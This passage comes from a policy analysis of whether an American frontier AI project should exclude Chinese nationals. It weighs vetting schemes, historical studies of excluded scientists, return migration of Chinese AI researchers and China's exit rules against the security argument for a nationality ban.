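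State employment law hinders the deeper checks. A California statute requires an employer that buys an investigative report on someone to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because the candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

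The federal government could help with this. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued about a week before the Anthropic letter, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one way they may help. The agencies could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress could override the state disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

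The plan is effectively an open rule with exceptions, because Chinese nationals would still face the licensing and arms rules. Part of the argument for foreign talent relies on the unreliable "Version 3.0" figures, but the vetting scheme doesn't depend on them.

The scheme would probably be more intrusive than its proposal suggests. Most employees are expected to need only the lightest check, which may be true of a whole company with its sales and legal staff. But researchers at a frontier lab use unreleased models in their daily work. On a core team of 300, perhaps 250 would fall into the middle or top tier, and nearly all the Chinese nationals among them would have continuing contact with people in China, if only their parents. If reviewers refused people over ordinary family contact, the scheme would bar mostly the same people as a listed-country rule, and some naturalized citizens too.

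Researchers who failed would have little chance to contest the result. If a government agency keeps its findings to itself and sends the lab a one-word recommendation, a researcher cannot correct a mistaken identity or explain a trip. The scheme would need an appeal process, perhaps with a reviewer from outside the agency who has a security clearance, but Khawam and Schnabel do not propose one.

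## What did earlier exclusions of scientists do to research?

The June lockout at Anthropic was too short to show what a lasting ban does to research. Governments have shut scientists out for much longer, and economists have had decades to measure the results. Their best studies are natural experiments, in which a political event removes or admits a group of scientists and some fields lose or gain far more people than others. Comparing those fields before and after the event helps separate its effect from other changes at the time.

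### The people left behind in Germany

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) counted 41 dismissals among 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, or 18%. The dismissed professors were on average seven years younger than those who stayed, and their papers had received 47% of the citations to the whole group's recent work.

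Some universities suffered far more than others. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin lost five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Replacing them took years, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a new professor's salary and a dismissed professor's pension.

Waldinger used these differences to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations and compared students in departments that lost professors with students elsewhere, before and after the dismissals. The table shows the estimated effect of a fall in quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

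| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of the fall in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | −13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | −10 percentage points |
| Had any citations over their career | 30% | −16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | −6.3 |

For an average student, this is a loss of slightly more than half on every measure. General turmoil is unlikely to explain the loss, because the estimate also compares departments that had dismissals with each other. In ten of those 18 departments, average faculty quality rose, because the professors who left had fewer citations than those who stayed.

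Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that professors who kept their jobs became less productive when their department lost eminent colleagues. Co-authors were an exception, as another version of the paper reports that the quality of a professor's co-author network strongly affected the professor's output.

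*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) cites later work by Waldinger, which found that departments with dismissals still suffered a large and lasting fall in output because they hired weaker people afterwards. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the dismissed scientists, from worse training for students and from worse recruitment.

Departures also spread through personal contacts. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to people who had emigrated in 1933 and 1934.

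### Exempt scientists who stopped coming

American immigration quotas in the 1920s targeted low-skilled workers from Eastern and Southern Europe, and the law exempted professors and students. From 1924, each country's quota was 2% of the number of people from that country counted in the 1890 census, before most immigrants from those regions had arrived.

Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, used the biographies of 82,094 American scientists to track arrivals before and after the 1924 immigration quotas. Before 1924, scientists born in Eastern and Southern Europe arrived in numbers similar to those from the north and west. Afterwards, arrivals from the east and south fell sharply, while those from the north and west kept growing. The economists estimate that the United States lost 1,164 scientists over about 30 years, or 38 a year. Around 670 of them would have come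 as students and 122 as professors, even though both groups were exempt from the quotas.

But the exemptions were narrower than they sound. Professors qualified only if they had been teaching for the previous two years, and students could enter only to study. A chemist in Warsaw with a new doctorate did not qualify as a professor, and a student who hoped to stay had no guarantee of being allowed to do so. Some of the missing scientists probably felt unwelcome, but others may have had sound practical reasons not to come.

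About 95% of the scientists from these regions who were already in the United States stayed, so anyone who judged the quotas by resignations would have concluded that they did little harm. A project that barred some nationalities but offered waivers to exceptional people could make the same mistake, because it would have no record of the people who never applied.

The economists sorted American scientists into 646 research fields in the physical sciences. They compared fields in which Eastern and Southern Europeans had been prominent before the quotas with fields in which they had not. After 1924, American scientists produced 30% fewer patents in the first group relative to the second. Canada did not restrict these immigrants and had no such decline, so a general loss of interest in the fields does not explain the American drop.

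The cause of the fall in patents is less certain than its size. Moser, Parsa and San attribute only about 6% of the 21,674 missing patents to inventions that the absent immigrants would have made. They attribute the rest to Americans, because fewer of them worked in these fields and those who did patented less. That implies about 15 lost American patents for every one lost directly, which is a very high ratio. The American share is also whatever remains after subtracting the direct loss from the total, so it would include the effect of anything else that held these fields back in the United States but not in Canada.

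Americans could lose collaborations when their country excludes a scientist, as the career of the Hungarian-born mathematician Paul Erdős shows. The United States refused to let Erdős back in from 1954 until 1963. Among his 100 most important collaborations, the American share of new co-authors fell from 60% before the refusal to 24% during those years.

### Can other researchers fill the gap?

If good candidates outnumber jobs, excluding some researchers may simply let others take their places. The best evidence for this comes from an arrival of scientists rather than an exclusion. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 active Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, examines what happened to 29,392 mathematicians already working there.

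American and Soviet mathematics had developed separately for decades, so the two countries had different strengths. Soviet mathematicians published heavily on differential equations and very little on statistics. The economists scored each American mathematician on how closely that person's earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields, then compared people with high and low scores before and after 1992.

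Compared with no correlation, a perfect correlation between an American mathematician's research fields and the Soviet mix of fields reduced their output by 0.13 papers a year. Over the 17 years to 2008 that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the American average of 6.8. Few Americans were near a perfect correlation. Among the ten most prolific, it ranged from about zero to 0.63, and a mathematician at 0.3 would have lost roughly a tenth of the average output. Some Americans also moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing, and those with the highest correlations became less likely to write a highly cited paper.

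The émigrés were outstanding mathematicians who published 27 papers each over the same period, four times the American average. Yet their papers only roughly made up for those the Americans no longer published. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers competed with the newcomers did worse, and this loss was larger than the gain. The United States might therefore have produced about as many mathematics papers if it had refused to admit the 336 émigrés.

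This is the strongest evidence that a head count overstates the loss from excluding people. But it depends on jobs being scarce. American universities had a limited number of mathematics posts in the early 1990s, and 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991.

Newcomers seem to have added much more where employers could expand. Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied 26 chemists who worked in the United States after the Nazis dismissed them. After 1933, patenting by US inventors grew 31% more in the 60 technology classes where these émigrés held patents than in 106 classes where only other German chemists held them.

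The economists checked whether the émigrés had simply moved into subjects that were already about to grow. They used the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they later went, to predict which American fields would benefit. This gave a larger increase of 71%. The estimates shrank most when the economists allowed for each class's earlier trend, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

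The growth in patenting came from people new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established American inventors did not become more productive. Chemical companies could hire the newcomers, and the patent office did not limit how many patents it granted, but a mathematics department with one vacancy could hire only one person. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the findings on chemists and those on mathematicians.

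American scientists became less productive when immigrants stopped coming in the 1920s, but American mathematicians also became less productive when immigrants arrived in the 1990s. These findings could both be right if immigrants bring useful ideas but also compete for jobs, with the balance depending on how many jobs there are.

There is good evidence that the Soviet mathematicians brought useful ideas. According to a 1990 New York Times article quoted by Borjas and Doran, Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor helped him. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* found that after 1990, teams grew faster in the subfields where Soviet work had been strong, and scholars in those subfields cited more Soviet work. This suggests that a count of papers misses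 part of what the newcomers contributed, although bigger teams and more citations don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

These comparisons all leave out what a rival gains. An American project that replaces a barred researcher with an equally capable American progresses just as fast, but it loses part of its lead if the barred researcher joins a competitor.

### Losing contact with foreign research

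The First World War divided scientists in Allied countries from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists kept up a boycott of their former enemies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effect on both sides, using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930.

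The share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war work did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists had not heard about the new research. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy, they would probably have dropped the older papers too.

The economists then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on the best research from their own country, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most in absolute terms, although they also had more to lose.

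War could have harmed these scientists in other ways, such as by drawing them into weapons work. But the results remain when the chemists, who did most of the weapons work, are excluded, and obituaries show that scientists who depended on foreign research did not die at a higher rate than others.

A hiring ban is much milder than this, because researchers on each side could still read the other's papers. The closest modern equivalent would be a nationality ban combined with a secret project and a general end to publication. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists in both camps suffered if they had relied on the other's best research, so a government that cut contact could hurt its own scientists as well as its rival's.

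### Two weapons programmes

In 1942, when the Manhattan Project began, a citizens-only rule would have admitted four of the five émigrés whom Moser, Voena and Waldinger name as its core. The project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of what America gained from foreign scientists, but Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann had become US citizens in 1937, and Edward Teller and Hans Bethe in 1941. The fifth, Leo Szilard, became a citizen in March 1943, after several years of work on chain reactions.

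The rule would also have excluded other senior people from the project. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen, and for most of 1942 he was legally an enemy alien. That December he led the team in Chicago that achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, and he became an American citizen in 1944. Emilio Segrè, another Italian, was already leading a group at the project's Los Alamos laboratory before he naturalized the same year. James Chadwick and Rudolf Peierls were British. A version of the rule that admitted citizens of allied countries would have let in the two Britons but not the Italians, and it would also have let in a Soviet spy on the British team.

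Naturalization was also faster then. Bethe and Teller both arrived in 1935 and became citizens six years later. A researcher born in China who finishes an American doctorate in 2026 might have to wait until 2036 for citizenship. The same rule would therefore bar more people of that calibre today than it would have in 1942.

Qian Xuesen's case is the best-known warning about driving a scientist out. Qian came from China to study in the United States in 1935 and helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government cleared him for secret work during the Second World War, although he was a Chinese citizen. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance because it suspected he had been a Communist, which he denied.

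When Qian tried to return to China, US authorities kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and soon headed China's new missile research institute. In 1966 China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

It's hard to say how much this one decision changed. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and engineers until 1960, so the programme would have existed without Qian. People remember him because the outcome was so spectacular, and they have forgotten most of the scientists who lost a clearance in those years and later did nothing of strategic importance. Still, the five-year delay did not remove his value to China, because he could organise a programme, train engineers and judge which designs were worth pursuing, and those skills don't go out of date quickly.

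### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. But the department often pursued academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022.

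Unlike a citizenship rule, the China Initiative also affected US citizens. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and naturalized US citizen, over his links with China, and they dropped the case a year later. The Initiative is therefore better evidence of how fear affects researchers than of what a project loses by excluding people.

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, surveyed Chinese scientists and engineers in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Kwan reports these results:

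- 61% were considering leaving the country.
- 72% did not feel safe as researchers there.
- 65% were worried about working with colleagues in China.
- 42% were afraid to carry out research.
- 86% said it had become harder to recruit outstanding students.

Researchers who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer a survey from a group that campaigns on the subject. Many people who consider leaving also never do. But fear can reduce research even if no one leaves. A scientist might, for example, stop applying for federal grants to avoid the disclosure forms.

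The number of scientists returning from the United States to China rose from an average of about 350 a year from 2000 to 2017 to about 1,200 a year from 2018 to 2021. The averages are based on Kwan's figures, taken from a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues, of 11,259 returns between 2000 and 2021, including 4,940 in the last four years.

The Initiative can't account for all of that increase, because returns had been growing for years. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which annual returns to China from all countries rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. China was raising its research budgets and offering better jobs throughout this period. Unlike the historical studies, neither set of figures has a comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of American pressure from the appeal of working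 in China. The Stanford study also counts people by ethnicity, which mixes US citizens with PRC nationals.

*The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines a related campaign and has a better design. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. The study compares American scientists who had collaborated with people in China to those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. The first group became less productive after the investigations began, especially when the comparison accounted for the papers' impact. Many of these scientists were not Chinese, so pressure aimed at Chinese scientists also reduced the productivity of people who worked with them.

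Pressure on researchers with links to China has returned in 2026. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, on a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of these researchers. Some had been questioned at the border or had their homes searched. Fisher said most of the investigations had not yet led to charges, which makes them hard for outsiders to count. His account may also be unrepresentative, because he hears mainly from people in legal trouble. But a researcher deciding whether to join an American project would probably give more weight to a colleague's account of a search than to the number of convictions.

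### How much of this applies to AI?

If a project recruited from the same mix of people as US-based conference authors, a rule barring PRC nationals might remove between a quarter and a third of its staff. German mathematics lost a smaller share in 1933 and 1934, but those dismissals were unusually damaging because the people who left were much more productive than those who stayed. Nobody has compared the productivity of Chinese researchers at frontier labs with that of their colleagues.

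AI research is also much more collaborative. A mathematician in 1930s Germany could do important work alone and may have worked little with others in the department. Most AI papers have several authors, and large training runs need far bigger teams. Waldinger's reassuring result about losing colleagues is therefore a poor guide to a frontier lab, where a lost colleague is often a lost co-author. Borjas and Doran describe research by Azoulay and colleagues that found scientists became much less productive after a star co-author died.

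A project that depends on computing power is more like the crowded mathematics departments of the 1990s. A lab can run only as many large experiments as its chips allow, however many researchers it employs. If it loses 50 people and has hundreds of good applicants, it can probably keep its chips just as busy. The lasting loss might therefore be small for most engineering jobs.

But somebody has to choose the experiments, and a bad choice wastes more money when each run is expensive. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that scientists who leave take with them the ability to identify "the most useful research questions". This knowledge is rarely written down, and a replacement may need years to acquire it. Most of a project's engineers will therefore probably be fairly easy to replace, but a few of its research leaders will be almost impossible to replace.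 In a field as small as alignment, those leaders could be a large part of the team.

The harm from excluding researchers also depends heavily on how long the project lasts. The dismissals affected German students throughout their careers, and the American quotas affected patents from the 1930s through the 1950s. If planners expect a project to reach its goal in three years, people who are now choosing where to do a doctorate will hardly affect it, and its main loss will be experienced staff. Over 15 years, the students who never came could easily matter more. Planners who expect AGI soon have reason to discount much of the historical evidence, but they also have less time to train replacements.

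## Where do excluded researchers go, and who stops coming?

A researcher whom a project turns away will find other work, and the harm from excluding them depends largely on what that work is. The best evidence about Chinese-educated researchers' choices comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who in 2025 revisited MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. In 2019, 100 of those authors had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved elsewhere.

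Of the 87 researchers, 41 now work for American companies and 40 are professors at American universities. The other six are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

The ten who went to China over the six years were influential. Sheehan and Zhuang describe nine of them: two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then started Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars and become a serious competitor. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other open Chinese models.

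A sample of 100 is also small. Even if it was random, the true share who moved to China could be from about 5% to 18%.

The 87 had visas, green cards or passports that let them stay, so their decisions can't show what they would have done if the law had barred them from their jobs. Those decisions do suggest that most would look for another American job first, because many had already put up with a lot to stay. From 2018, Chinese applicants faced long delays in renewing their visas. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Some engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

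### More are going back

The share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who were back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas, speaking to KrASIA, estimated from personal acquaintance that about 30% go home and 70% stay in the United States.

Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of ten in 100 is lower because they started with people who already had a place at an American institution. The 28% also includes people who went home straight after graduating and people who studied in countries other than the United States. The 28% may be slightly too high, because someone who joins a secretive American lab and stops publishing drops out of the count, while a professor in Beijing stays in it.

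For recent graduates, though, the return rate could still rise. *China AI Atlas*, an online database of AI researchers with Chinese affiliations, has 164 people in its 2015 cohort of PhD graduates and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort. People in its older cohorts often returned years after their studies, following a postdoc or a first job in industry. Many of the recent graduates who studied abroad haven't reached that stage.

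Some Chinese researchers would return home whatever Washington did. ICAS points out that China's one-child policy produced roughly 150 million only children, the oldest of whom are now in their thirties and forties. An engineer in California with no siblings may go home to care for elderly parents, and easier visas or a higher salary would not change that.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

In October 2026 several news outlets reported a ratio that seems to contradict all this and could suggest that hardly anybody goes back to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one in China "made the opposite journey". Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described the one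 as having made "the reverse move from the United States to China".

The ratio comes from the Carnegie Endowment's study of authors at NeurIPS 2025. It compares authors who took a first degree in China and work in the United States with those who took one in the United States and work in China. The study's other head counts imply that the first group has about 1,270 people, so the second would have only slightly more than 40.

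Neither group includes returnees like Yang. The ratio excludes people who work in the country where they took their first degree, so it leaves out an author with a first degree from Tsinghua, a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and a job in Beijing. It also counts where people were in 2025, not how many moved that year. And it doesn't show who is American, so some of the 40-odd may be Chinese citizens who went to an American college at 18 and later returned home.

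The equivalent ratio for 2022 was 46 to one. The large difference over three years may reflect the much smaller 2022 sample, which probably included so few American-educated authors in China that a few more could have changed the ratio substantially. The safest conclusion is that China attracts very few researchers who went to college in America.

### DeepSeek's researchers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American labs in January 2025. Only 24% had any American ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States.

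In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers, covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. No American hiring rule could have hindered these 145, because they never needed an American job or degree.

The 80 authors who had worked or studied at an American institution were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for all the authors was 681. A few highly cited authors can pull an average well above a median, but the gap is large. Foreign experience also seems more common near the top of the company. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* wrongly describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", although the company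 does depend mainly on people trained there.

Zegart and Johnston also report that 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that people who had spent five or more years in the United States were no less likely to return. The 70% figure isn't a general return rate, because everyone in the sample had contributed to a DeepSeek paper. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who joined Google and stayed there had almost no chance of being included. The study is much better evidence of what returnees can contribute. A rule that pushed more experienced people out of American labs would give Chinese companies the kind of researcher they have fewest of.

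### People who never arrive

Sheehan and Zhuang worried less about researchers leaving the United States than about new ones not coming, and the Carnegie Endowment's later figures support them. The share of China-educated authors working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. At the 2022 rate, roughly 700 more of the 5,900 or so China-educated authors in the 2025 sample would have been working abroad. About seven in ten of those who work abroad are in the United States, which suggests an American shortfall of nearly 500, a large number compared with the 1,270 who were there.

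Deterrence explains only part of this. Chinese universities and companies have grown quickly, and many of their new NeurIPS authors might never have considered emigrating.

The main visa restriction the Carnegie Endowment refers to is a 2020 presidential order that suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. According to The News International, Washington has tightly controlled visas for students from universities connected with China's military-civil fusion policy, under which civilian and military institutions share technology. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article in which Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, urged the government to revoke the order. Because a doctorate takes about five years, students the order kept out in 2020 and 2021 would have been publishing their best early work between 2022 and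 2025. The order could therefore have contributed to the change even though it took effect before the 2022 conference.

There seems to be no public count of visa refusals among AI researchers. Such a count would leave out people who never applied, who may be the larger group. According to *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins*, many young Chinese are choosing not to study in America at all. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told KrASIA, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too". Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing might have been a compromise, but the student had heard a rumour that staff there couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, and thought joining a Chinese company directly made more sense.

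Rules can also deter people well into their careers. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, where he and his colleagues published ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. The ResNet paper is the most cited research paper of this century, according to a Nature count reported by 凤凰网. He now has tenure at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. A listed-country rule could turn away a PRC national at the same stage, after their best-known work was public and another country had paid for their training.

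The evidence on current arrivals is mixed. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a Stanford finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle. Yet the share of US-based NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. These findings are compatible because people who arrived in 2018 can keep publishing in the United States for decades after new arrivals stop. Experts cited by Prokerala similarly say that many of the researchers in the 2025 sample decided to study or work in America years ago, before the latest visa limits and research cuts.

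A hiring rule at one project would probably deter fewer students than a visa ban, but many students come partly for the chance to work at a frontier lab. If a PRC national starting a first American research job today had to wait until becoming a citizen around 2036 to join the project, a doctorate in California would be worth less to that person than one in Beijing followed by immediate work on a leading Chinese model.

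Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects star researchers and founders to keep moving between the US and China while students and mid-career engineers move less. A waiver for exceptional people would help the stars and founders but not the students and engineers, who are more numerous and do much of a lab's daily work.

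A lab can drive people away without excluding anyone. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) profiles a physicist who worked at Anthropic for about a year, helped build Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left in September 2025. Yao gave Anthropic's anti-China stance as a reason for leaving, though this is one person's account and people usually have several reasons for changing jobs. Yao then joined Google DeepMind, so the United States did not lose a researcher.

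Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Readers who confuse the two could easily think that a top researcher went to China because of Anthropic's politics.

### China's recruitment and exit rules

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets foreign science and technology professionals work in the country without an employer to sponsor them. The government also offers generous research grants, and it is making it harder for some of China's own scientists to leave. According to ICAS, the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie said Chinese universities see American policy as "a gift from Trump".

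Companies also recruit. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego, where they hoped to find Chinese graduates of American universities. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are giving engineers shares so that they stay.

Judging by the 40-odd American-educated authors in China, these efforts have brought in few foreigners, but they have probably done more to attract returnees. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites a CNN count of at least 85 US-based scientists who had joined Chinese institutions full time since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. The count covers all the sciences, and journalists probably hear about professors more often than about engineers at private companies, so people who left AI jobs could be a small part of the count or largely missing from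 it.

The exit rules could matter more to a joint project. In May 2026 Bloomberg News reported that China had restricted overseas travel by top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), the government feared that Western companies would poach these staff. On 15 September, new rules gave officials wider powers to stop people leaving the country.

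Reports differ on how wide these powers are. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026) describes an exit ban on people who engage in illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes a ban on citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security, which could include almost anyone with valuable knowledge. The state-run China Daily's wording is closer to ABC's but covers people whom officials merely suspect of breaking export or technology trade rules.

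Suppose a joint project built its laboratory in Switzerland and hired people of any nationality. Chinese engineers could apply, but the Chinese government would still decide which of them could leave the country. In practice it would nominate the Chinese staff, and it might prefer politically reliable people to the best researchers. An engineer who visited family in China might also be unable to return to work. The founding treaty would have to guarantee free movement for staff, or the project would need a second site in China, which would make its secrets harder to protect.

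China's exit rules make some losses harder to reverse for an American project that bars PRC nationals. If the United States later lifted its ban, people who had gone back to China might no longer be free to leave. Some barred researchers will anticipate this and choose a job in Toronto or Singapore instead, so the rules could also reduce the number who go back.

### What would barred researchers work on?

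If one American project barred PRC nationals and the other frontier labs did not, most of the people it turned away would have good alternatives nearby. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind, according to figures in Fortune (2026). A company that doubles its research and engineering staff every year can easily absorb a few dozen experienced people.

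Top researchers also change labs often. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced two days later that he was moving from DeepMind to Anthropic. Less famous researchers have fewer offers, and those on H-1B visas who lose their jobs normally have only 60 days to find another sponsor.

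These options shrink if the government applies the rule to every frontier lab or gives one project a monopoly. The barred researchers could still become professors, work on smaller models or join an ordinary software company. Some would accept that, but others chose their careers to work on the most advanced systems, and for them China would be the obvious place to continue. Britain, Canada or Singapore might be an alternative. About three in ten of the China-educated authors who work outside China are already in countries other than the United States. An allied-only project with the same ban would close many of those jobs to them too.

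The table gives rough guesses at where barred PRC nationals would be after a few years. The top row starts from Sheehan and Zhuang's results and the middle row from the 28% return rate. The bottom row starts from the earlier estimates, which imply that 45% to 75% of Chinese-educated researchers without US citizenship also lack a green card and would have to leave.

| What the government does | Other work in the US | A third country | China |
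| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars them from one project; other frontier labs can hire them | 80–90% | 3–7% | 5–15% |
| Bars them from all US frontier work; visas stay valid | 55–75% | 5–15% | 15–35% |
| Bars them from all US frontier work and ends their visas | 20–50% | 10–25% | 35–60% |

If a project of 300 turned away 75 people, between 4 and 11 of them would go to China in the first case, and between 26 and 45 in the third. The ranges in the last two rows could be badly wrong, because no modern government has tried either policy on AI researchers.

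One argument against exclusion is that it would move researchers from safety-minded labs to less careful ones. The argument holds only if a barred researcher joins another lab that trains frontier models, that lab is less careful than the project, and the researcher makes a real difference there.

The argument is fairly weak when other American labs are hiring. Most barred researchers would stay in the United States, and a move like Yao's from Anthropic to Google DeepMind doesn't obviously make the world more dangerous. The ban could still do some harm if governments had set up the project because they thought the private labs were reckless, since it would send experienced people back to those labs.

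The argument is much stronger with a monopoly, because any barred researcher who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have to go abroad, most likely to China. It is hard to judge whether Chinese labs are less careful, because companies publish safety policies and test results, but outsiders rarely see what happens when a safety concern would delay a release. ByteDance and DeepSeek both do some safety work. But a lab that is trying to catch up has less time for safety, and a project that planned to use its lead to slow down would be less able to do so if its former staff helped a rival close the gap.

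How much difference one researcher makes in China depends partly on access to chips. Sheehan and Zhuang say the United States has a major edge in access to the most advanced chips. A Chinese lab short of chips would gain less from one more engineer than from someone who already knows which experiments failed at an American lab. Losing senior researchers would therefore do the most damage. They can also build a team around themselves, as Yang did at Moonshot and Qian Xuesen did in China's missile programme.

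Barred alignment researchers are a partial exception. One who joined ByteDance's safety department might make its models safer, which would benefit everyone. But some alignment methods also make a model more useful, which would help the company compete. A researcher who stayed in the United States under a monopoly could study open models such as Kimi at a university or a nonprofit. This work would be useful but would not give the project another person to check its own newest model.

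## How much security does exclusion by nationality buy?

A project that bars PRC nationals loses researchers, and some of them end up working for competitors. In return, it lowers the chance that an employee will pass its secrets to the Chinese government. The size of this benefit depends mainly on how much more likely a PRC national is to leak than a colleague doing the same job. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for AI researchers, so the evidence comes from a few prosecutions and from counts of spies in the whole US population.

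### The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion mainly argue that the Chinese state can force Chinese researchers to help it even if they aren't disloyal. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty reaches abroad, and Beijing can't easily enforce it against an engineer in San Francisco. But officials could threaten the engineer's parents in Wuhan with the loss of a pension or a passport, and Harris and Harris report pressure of this kind.

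A foreign government can threaten a researcher years after they pass a background check. The Washington Examiner's *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy* argues that immigrants who decide to spy only after they reach the United States are especially hard to detect. Vetting works best on people who already have something to hide, and a researcher whom nobody has threatened yet does not. A nationality ban avoids this problem because it doesn't require predicting what anyone will do.

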